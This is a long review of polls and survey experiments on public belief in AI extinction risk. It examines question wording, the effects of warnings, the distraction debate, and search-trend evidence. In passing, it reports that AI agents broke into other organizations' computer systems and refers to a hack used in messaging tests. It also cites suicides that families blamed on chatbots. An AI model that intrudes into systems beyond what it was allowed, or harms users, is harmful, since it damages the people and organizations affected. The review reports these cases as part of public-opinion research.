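The poll's timing and question order could have raised that figure. It came within weeks of the pause letter, and an earlier question described the letter and its mention of "profound risks to society and humanity." But question order probably made little difference, because YouGov again found nearly half concerned in a follow-up later that month that also asked about other ways humanity might end. At least four of those worried more people than AI did.

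By late 2024 the figure had fallen 10 points, more than three times what sampling error would explain. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36 percent of the 1,110 adults YouGov polled between November 27 and December 3 were very or somewhat concerned. A later YouGov poll in 2025 found that concern had risen again since March of that year. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

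Prompted concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the Existential Risk Observatory's measure of unprompted awareness edged up by April 2024 and was clearly higher by December 2025. Many people who said they were concerned in 2023 had presumably never thought of AI as a cause of extinction until the pollster mentioned it, so their concern could fade as news coverage declined. The number of people who thought of it unprompted could still grow.

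Worry was also widespread before the warnings of 2023. In February of that year, a month before the pause letter, a Monmouth University poll found that 55 percent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Monmouth and YouGov worded their questions differently, so comparing their polls can't show whether concern rose or fell that spring.

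People who say they know a lot about AI are more concerned about it than the public as a whole. In the late 2024 poll, 49 percent of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Some of them may have overstated their knowledge, and people who fear AI may read more about it.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

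Days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 U.S. adults and asked whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59 percent of adults agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The poll also asked whether they supported the statement, and 58 percent did while 22 percent opposed it.

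These people did not have to choose between AI and another priority, and survey respondents tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. In the same survey, 68 percent worried about negative effects of AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all, which suggests that many of those who agreed did not feel strongly about it.

Rethink Priorities had also asked about daily worry in mid-April, in a poll of 2,444 U.S. adults. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google and the heads of the main AI laboratories signed the extinction statement. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21 to 24 percent. By Rethink Priorities' estimate, a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The samples were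 large enough to show a big jump in daily worry, and there was none.

#### Why some people disagreed

In a further survey, David Moss asked 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One comment could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Percent of those who disagreed |
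|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22 |
| Humans will keep control | 9 |
| AI brings benefits | 9 |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5 |
| The fear is science fiction | 3 |

The most common objection was to comparing AI with other risks. Many people accepted that AI was a problem but thought that ranking it with nuclear war was excessive, and others considered climate change more urgent. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43 percent against 28 percent). So the 26 percent who disagreed with the statement include people who would support action on AI. Leaving out nuclear war might have won some of them over, but it might also have made the statement sound less serious to those who agreed.

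Several of the people who did not yet see a threat judged AI by the products they owned. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages." Another, who had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, observed that everyone was still here 39 years later. Since these comments were made in 2023, AI agents have broken into other organizations' computer systems, so it may now be harder to argue that AI is too primitive to be dangerous or that people will always control it.

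Moss cautioned that people may invent reasons afterward for a reaction they can't explain. The sample was also unweighted and few people disagreed, so the order of the reasons is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

### Why the figures differ so much

Two later polls asked about likelihood instead of concern. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The magazine The Argument ran that poll between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the autumn, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of extinction.

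Agreement was much higher in Australia. In a survey of a representative sample in early 2024, four in five Australians said that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*).

| What people did or said | Country and date | Percent |
|---|---|---|
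| Named AI among three likely causes of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | Britain, 2024 | 9 |
| Named AI among three likely causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | U.S., August 2026 | 34 |
| Called extinction from AI likely (Jain) | U.S. voters, mid-2026 | 27 |
| Saw a high risk of extinction (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos) | U.S., autumn 2026 | 33 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (MarketingProfs, from YouGov) | U.S., late 2024 | 36 |
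| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | U.S., April 2023 | 46 |
| Agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority (Rethink Priorities) | U.S., June 2023 | 59 |
| Agreed that catastrophic risk should be a global priority (Noetel and colleagues) | Australia, early 2024 | 80 |

When YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes of extinction in 2023 and let them pick up to three, 17 percent picked AI or robots. That was almost twice the share who wrote it down unaided when Rethink Priorities asked an open question a year later. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38 percent picking it from YouGov's list and 58 percent naming it in the open question. Most people seem to have picked only two items from the list but filled in three blanks in the open question, which should have raised the open-question figures for every cause, yet the figure for AI was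 still lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it, or may think of it but be afraid of looking silly.

People can also be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. A parent who puts the chance at 5 percent can truthfully say that it is unlikely and that they are very concerned about it. Moss criticized both the YouGov and the Monmouth questions for combining how people feel with what they expect to happen. According to PauseAI's summary of a United Kingdom poll by Public First, respondents put the probability of extinction from AI at 9 percent, yet about half said they were very or somewhat worried about it.

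Even questions about likelihood can produce nearly opposite results. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered verbal options in a poll, and an estimated 66 percent of Americans chose "not at all likely." Its June poll asked for a percentage instead. Only an estimated 13 percent would have answered exactly zero, and the median answer was 15 percent. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in seven weeks. Part of the gap comes from the time frames, because the April poll asked about the next 10 and 50 years and the June poll about the period up to 2100. Probably more of it comes from people's reluctance to answer zero even when they think something won't happen.

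In June, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction was 26 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled the mean up, so saying that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction would describe few of them.

Respondents can also endorse claims that are hard to reconcile when they consider each question separately. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* based its headline on an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo. In the same survey, 61 percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

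One-sided wording may affect poll results less than its critics assume. In April 2023 YouGov split a sample into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent among those given no introduction, 61 percent among those told that technology leaders had called for a pause, and 60 percent among those given arguments from both sides. However, this tested only one policy question, and the result may not apply to the extinction statement, which is a claim about priorities that few people had considered before.

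The Australian question used the word "catastrophic", which covers attacks on power grids and engineered diseases, whereas the American survey asked whether people agreed with a statement that mentioned extinction. Nearly a quarter of the Americans who disagreed did so because they did not believe in extinction, so the milder word may explain a good part of the 21-point gap between the countries. The rest could come from real differences in opinion, the eight months between the surveys, or how the researchers recruited and weighted their samples.

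### Differences between the parties

Democrats and Republicans barely differed in the April 2023 poll on AI and the end of the human race. In a more recent survey, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end humanity. The question did not specify AI, and some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so the two polls can't establish that AI risk has become a partisan issue.

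Democrats and Republicans differ more over regulating AI than over whether it will do harm. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, majorities in both parties said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the share was 80 percent among Democrats and 58 percent among Republicans. The parties were only 5 points apart on whether AI's effect on the country would be negative (41 and 36 percent). Republicans who expect harm seem less inclined than Democrats who do to want the federal government to deal with it.

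Republicans also reported hearing less about AI. Seventy-two percent had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 81 percent of Democrats.

Party differences are not the same in Britain, where Rethink Priorities found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction, although the party's manifesto had raised no concerns about it. These voters rarely named climate change, which left room for another answer in a list of three. The result may therefore reflect their views on the climate more than their views on AI.

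### Where extinction ranks among other fears

Americans expect AI to do many ordinary kinds of harm. Annenberg asked about its likely effect over ten years on 13 areas of life, which did not include human survival. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on personal privacy, 61 percent on children's safety online, 58 percent on jobs and 51 percent on the accuracy of news and information. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected good than harm.

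Surveys that ask about extinction find it far down the list of concerns. In the YouGov survey on technology in general, 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development, but only 41 percent about the end of the human race. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found a similar gap for AI specifically, with 73 percent seeing a high risk of hacking and 33 percent a high risk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by advocates who tested messages about AI, also found existential risk at the bottom, with jobs and children at the top. It argues that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate extinction to their own lives.

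Fears about how AI will affect everyday life have also grown quickly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. Opposition to new data centers near people's homes rose from 49 to 61 percent in the four months between the two Annenberg surveys, but the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not change measurably.

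Someone may think hacking is far more likely than extinction but extinction is far worse, so people's ranking of harms by likelihood may differ from their ranking by importance. When Australians were asked what the government should focus on, 64 percent chose catastrophic outcomes, 25 percent job losses and 5 percent bias, according to PauseAI. "Catastrophic" is again a broad word, but these answers suggest that people who rank extinction low among the harms they expect may still want officials to try to prevent the worst outcomes.

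American voters, however, rarely rank AI among the most important issues. In the poll for The Argument, Jain reported that only 6 percent of voters put it in their top two. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but 25 percent of all voters thought so and still left it out of their top two, which leaves only about 2 percent who expected extinction and ranked AI there. About one in thirteen of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

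Some of these voters may have thought that politicians could do nothing about it, or that it would happen long after their lifetimes. Others probably had no settled belief and gave the pollster an answer they would not have acted on. Rethink Priorities' results make that plausible, since the public looked mostly dismissive with one set of answer options and fairly alarmed with another.

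## Experiments that show people a warning and measure the effect

People with no settled belief about AI may answer a pollster differently after reading a warning. An ordinary poll can't isolate that effect, because people who have read warnings probably follow the news more closely than others, and some were already worried. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants read the warning. With enough participants, those who read it and those who don't will be alike on average in age, politics, earlier worries and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. If the two groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference.

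The effect of a warning is the average answer of the group that read it minus the average answer of the group that didn't. Anything that influences both groups equally, such as an odd question or that morning's news, cancels out. Several tests of AI warnings have no comparison group, and these tend to report the largest effects.

### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested warnings on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through the paid-survey site Prolific. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

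Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read five about AI's immediate harms, the third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

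The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The June participants also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this result is less certain. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance alone. Correcting for this raised the result's p-value from 0.04 to 0.25.

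After their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that their question about AI's capabilities might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about each. The effects they report for existential risk are all on the capability question. Someone can think AI is capable of killing everyone without expecting it to, so these results are better evidence that the headlines changed what people thought AI could do than that they changed what people expected.

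Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, other researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. A control group read only a one-sentence definition. The risk article lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while the benefits article raised them by 0.40. The articles had less effect on policy views. The risk article raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the benefits article had no clear effect.

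In an earlier experiment by a different team, participants read a single sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who had not read it. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that the amount of detail in a warning matters, although they differed in many other ways. The 400-word article was about errors, surveillance and lost skills, so its effect can't be used to estimate that of an extinction warning.

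The researchers may have inflated the article's effect by ending the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. This rule didn't apply to the control group, which had 1,330 people, compared with 877 for the risk article and 829 for the benefits article. If part of that gap came from removing impatient readers, the remaining readers were not quite comparable with the control group.

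### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

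*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. The paper accepts that investment in AI grew and that technology executives became prominent in policy debates, but questions whether talk of existential risk caused either. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did bring in money and attention, current harms would not necessarily get less of either. The paper accepts that a warning could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down present problems.

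Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the complaint is true of ordinary readers. If the critics were right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms as less serious than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Probability of such a result by chance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
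| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI is capable of causing them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are rises, not the falls that critics predicted, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the only support for distraction in the three experiments. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one per category. The uncorrected p-value for the June result implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points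 is unlikely. Chance does not easily explain the difference between the May and June results, but it may be partly because half the May sample was British.

Participants also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, regardless of which headlines they had read. This fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk ranked last among the themes.

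Rating scales don't force a choice, however. A participant can give every danger a 9, but a senator with time for one hearing or an editor with one space on the front page has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are fairly good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make the public care less about bias or misinformation, but they did not test whether warnings affect research budgets or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in its review of the debate, leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes put the finding modestly in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

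### Before-and-after tests

A simpler way to test a warning is to question the same people before and after they see it. The Existential Risk Observatory did this in December 2022 with ten news items about AI and human extinction, each shown to 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. On average, 40 percent of them added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it higher. In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 50 Americans each, and that share ranged from about 30 percent for two Fox News items to 52 percent for one from The Economist. Participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10, and the averages rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

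These effects are much bigger than those Hoes and Gilardi found, but there was no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing a news item in between. People who get the same question about AI and extinction before and after reading an article on that subject can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The 40 percent figure also counts people who moved AI up their list without subtracting those who moved it down, so even random changes in answers would have looked like a gain in awareness. The rise from 13.5 to 20.3 percent does not have this problem because it is based on the average of all answers, but people guessing the hoped-for answer could still have inflated it.

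The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that trusted outlets were more effective, since more than 80 percent of participants trusted The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with around 58 percent for Fox News. But with only 50 people per item, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 19 points between the highest and lowest scores of seven equally effective items. The actual gap was about 22 points, so the ranking is very weak evidence that some items were more effective than others.

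For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. It asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One of the eleven was a dummy, included as a rough check on guessing. It had the same introduction as the rest, in which people were told they would see an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

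In the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would still have occurred about 6 times in 100. The average estimate began at 24 percent and rose by "about 1.3%" (almost certainly percentage points) for the real arguments. Two of the real arguments were less effective at raising estimates than the one about music. AI Impacts called the poll small and scrappy, and said that the answers were often hard to make sense of.

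In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This matters for real warnings because journalists who cover an open letter usually also quote someone who disagrees with it.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, used a weaker design. He had 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, read one of four short texts about AI risk. He did not ask for their views beforehand. He asked afterward whether the text had changed their level of concern, and 79 percent said it had made them more concerned. Most people would find it awkward to tell a researcher that his text had not affected them. Wilson also described the impact as moderate, based on a statistic called Cohen's f. In his analysis, it measures how much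 the effects of the four texts differed from one another, not how much the texts changed people's concern, and he found no statistically significant difference between them.

#### An evening at Harvard

People at a public lecture may pay closer attention than people doing paid surveys. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and Soares also took questions from the audience.

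Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but only because the survey used broad ranges of probability and the middle answer moved up to the next range.

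Newcomers moved most.

| How much people had heard about the topic before | Number of people | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the last figure means little. The overall pattern is still plausible, because people who have heard the arguments before have less to learn from them, and people who know the field can raise objections that newcomers can't. One AI expert in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) read a text about AI risk and complained that its extrapolation of progress resembled the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of Moore's law. In the experiments by Iyengar and colleagues, viewers who argued mentally with the news also shifted less.

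The Harvard audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and 93 percent already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who analyzed the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates after the talk, even though the poll was anonymous. The 6-point rise shows that a receptive audience can give higher estimates after an hour of argument, but it would be a poor guide to how most people would react to a headline.

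### Whether the messenger matters

The closest published test of whether a speaker's identity makes a message about AI more effective is about electricity use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts, which presented AI as either good or bad for the environment and came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

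The content of the texts affected beliefs much more than their source did. On a scale from −100 to 100, where the control group averaged 8.5, the negative texts lowered belief in AI's environmental benefits by 29 points and the positive ones raised it by 21. A negative text lowered belief by 30 points when it came from a news outlet and by 28 when it came from a scientist. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source clearly affected only one, people's preference for AI-enabled refrigerators. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating that compared four types of source and found no difference between them.

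This is decent evidence that an anonymous scientist adds little to the effect of a news report. It is weaker evidence about how much Geoffrey Hinton would add. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers in both conditions could assume the claim had scientific support. A claim about power consumption is also easier to believe than one about extinction, and readers might want better credentials for the more extreme claim.

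Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, released data from an experiment with a wider range of sources. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk from AI, attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. The release includes the design and raw answers but doesn't estimate how much the source mattered. Each combination of the six sources and two versions of the risk had only about 53 people, so the experiment could detect only large differences between combinations.

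Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reactions. In July 2026, Engagious told separate groups of liberals and conservatives that they should worry about catastrophic risks because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face hack. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect," and participants stopped treating the danger as conjecture.

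Engagious published no numbers and did not assign people to scripts at random. Between the two rounds, it also changed other parts of the script, including adding a passage that acknowledged how much the subject sounded like science fiction. The account of the hack may therefore explain only part of the difference between the rounds. Most participants had not heard of the hack before, which suggests that much of the public can remain unaware of even a dramatic event for weeks. In the July groups, people supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

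An appeal to expert opinion can backfire. Of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts test, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. One reader suggested that this was because the text gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Participants had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11, so many of them learned that experts were less worried than they were. With around 45 people per argument, the last place could be due to chance, but the explanation is credible and would apply to any warning that gives a number meant to alarm people who already expected a higher one.

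Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's first study disagreed about why a CNN video had worked so well. One credited the fame of Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, and another credited the writer James Barrat's smooth delivery. The study can't resolve this because no group saw the same arguments from an unknown speaker. I found no experiment that attaches a celebrity's name to a warning about AI.

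### Why effects may shrink outside a survey

In most of these studies, people had little choice about reading the warning. Zhang's participants had to keep the Weibo post on screen for 40 seconds, and the study that used a 400-word article excluded anyone who skimmed it. Outside a study, many of the same people would have scrolled past. Participants also read the warning without the rebuttals, other news and everyday concerns that would normally compete for their attention, and they answered questions minutes later, while it was still fresh. Some could tell what the researcher was looking for and may have tried to provide it. A control group reduces this last problem but does not remove it, because only the people who read about extinction have a reason to think the study is about their fear of it.

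One-off experiments can also miss some of a warning's effect. People may encounter a real letter several times, through different outlets and friends, and each exposure could add to its effect. The participants Hoes and Gilardi recruited in 2024 had also lived through a year of real warnings. If those warnings had already changed the control group's views, comparing it with people who read five more headlines would measure only the effect of the extra headlines.

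However, longer exposure outside a survey can still have only a small effect. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 American election campaign. Researchers used quizzes with rewards to get people to follow progressive creators on social media, and re-interviewed participants before and after the election. One group became more favorable to the Democratic Party by about 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Many people have firm views on party politics, so attitudes to AI might shift more easily.

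No known study has re-interviewed people weeks after showing them an AI warning. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its effects lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. How long a warning affects people is a separate question from how quickly news coverage declines, because people can forget a warning while newspapers are still covering it.

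The combined effect of limited reach and forgetting is easy to calculate. The average change in the whole population is

effect on people who see the warning × share who see it × share of the effect that lasts

In the Existential Risk Observatory's survey, the estimated chance of extinction rose by 6.8 points after people saw a warning. If the effect is the same outside the survey, 20 percent of adults see the warning, and half the effect remains at the time of a later poll, the population average would rise by 6.8 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.68 points.

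Twenty percent of American adults would be a very large audience. ControlAI, an AI safety group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow that received 1.8 million views (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if each view came from a different American adult, the episode would have reached about 0.7 percent of the adult population.

| Assumed effect right after seeing the warning | Lasting rise if 20% of adults see it | Lasting rise if 0.7% see it |
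|---|---|---|
| 6.8 points (Existential Risk Observatory) | 0.68 points | 0.02 points |
| 1.3 points (AI Impacts) | 0.13 points | 0.005 points |

Polls of the usual size would miss even the largest of these changes. If the standard deviation of people's estimates of the chance of extinction is 28 points (another assumption), two polls of 1,000 people each can detect a change in the average only when it exceeds about 2.5 points. To detect a rise of 0.68 points, each poll would need about 13,000 people.

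## Searches, news coverage and repeated polls before and after warnings

A warning that reached a fifth of American adults could shift the average estimate of extinction risk by less than ordinary polls can detect. Its effect might be easier to see elsewhere: in what people type into search engines, in how many stories journalists write, or in answers to simpler questions that pollsters repeat. Researchers look for such effects with an event study, which compares a measure shortly before and shortly after a date. The estimated effect is

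(level after − level before) − change expected without the warning

The hard part is estimating how much attention would have changed without the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly searches about AI rise from 100 to 130 after an open letter, but had already been growing by 10 a week. The letter can account for about 20 of the extra 30. If a company released a popular chatbot in the same week, that release would account for some of the 20, and the search data can't show how much.

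When researchers compare attention just before and just after a warning, other causes are less likely to explain the change. Search data are available by the day or week, which allows such close comparisons, while polls take days to conduct and are often months apart. But even a close comparison can't separate the effect of a warning from that of an event just before it. GPT-4, for example, was released just before the pause letter.

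### Searches in the spring of 2023

Trippenbach and colleagues plotted worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. The statement very probably caused the peak, because few people would have had another reason to search for that phrase that week. An international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 had little effect on searches for the phrase.

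Trippenbach and colleagues don't put a number on the size of the peak or say how long it lasted. Their tool, Google Trends, doesn't report how many people searched. For each term it gives

100 × (share of all searches at that time ÷ highest share on the graph)

The highest point on a graph of search interest is always 100, whether it stands for a thousand searches or a million. The paper describes interest in "AI extinction" as growing from a very low base, but that base is low only compared with the peak.

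Adding a much more popular term to the graph makes the other lines look flat. Suppose searches for "AI regulation" triple from 2 to 6 per million after a warning, and searches for "AI suicide" later reach 600 per million (these numbers are also invented). On its own graph, "AI regulation" rises from 33 to 100. On a shared graph, it rises from about 0.3 to 1, which looks like a flat line.

Many people who noticed the statement would never have searched for it. Some would have learned all they wanted from a front-page report that experts fear extinction, and others might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or asked a chatbot. A worldwide graph of an English phrase also misses people who search in other languages. The peak is good evidence that the statement made some people curious, but it is a poor measure of how many noticed it.

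Other records could help fill this gap. Wikipedia publishes the actual number of daily visits to each article, so a researcher could see how many extra visits the article on existential risk from AI received and how soon they stopped. A count of news stories would show whether a warning got enough coverage for the public to notice it. Many stories but few searches would suggest that people saw the warning and didn't want to know more, while few stories would suggest that most people never saw it. Trippenbach and colleagues judge that the extinction statement captured more public and media attention than any other such effort, but they don't count stories.

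Their graphs also show that searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, when newspapers covered the suicide of a man in Belgium. This coverage came soon after the pause letter, so polls taken that month could reflect both events, including the YouGov poll that found 46 percent of Americans concerned about the end of the human race.

Polls from that spring lack good baselines. In mid-May, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a survey that Ipsos conducted for the news agency. It came after the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but before the extinction statement. Without an earlier poll using the same question, the result can't show whether either event changed anyone's mind.

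Voters' opinion of AI improved after the extinction statement, according to a series of polls reported by Napolitan News Service (2025). Three weeks after the statement, 34 percent of registered voters said that AI programs like ChatGPT were bad for America and 35 percent said they were good. By July 2025, 28 percent said bad and 48 percent said good. If the warnings of 2023 had turned people against AI, the effect had faded or something else, such as people's own experience with chatbots, had outweighed it.

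### Whether warnings raised interest in regulation

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues used the search data in a broader argument that warnings about extinction don't mobilize the public. They accept that such warnings attract news coverage, but find little strong evidence that the coverage increased public interest in regulating AI. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead.

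The graph cited for the claim about regulation plots searches for "AI extinction," which rose when the extinction statement came out, but not searches for regulation. A later graph adds "AI regulation" and supports the claim better. The paper reports that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose family blamed a chatbot.

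That rise suggests that a story about AI can prompt people to search for regulation, so the earlier flat line can't simply mean that nobody searches for the subject. The flat line is still weak evidence that the 2023 warnings had no effect. The large peak for "AI suicide" sets the scale of the graph, so a modest rise in searches for "AI regulation" in 2023 could be too small to see. Far more people were also using chatbots by 2025, and more of them may have had a practical reason to look up the rules.

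Searches for "AI extinction" had a second, smaller peak in 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide coverage. But they date the peak to mid-August and the coverage to late August, so either one of the dates is imprecise or the peak came before the coverage.

A lack of searches also doesn't mean a lack of support. About six in ten Americans told YouGov in April 2023 that they favored a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, and they could hold that opinion without ever searching for "AI regulation" on Google. Trippenbach and colleagues are mostly interested in whether people will act, and searching is a better sign of that than agreeing with a pollster. They acknowledge that search data are volatile, react to the news, and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

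The paper gives three reasons why extinction warnings fail. People avoid thinking about death, they struggle to relate extinction to their own lives, and they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to them. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested them directly for AI.

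The message test is its best evidence. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages about AI, and participants picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

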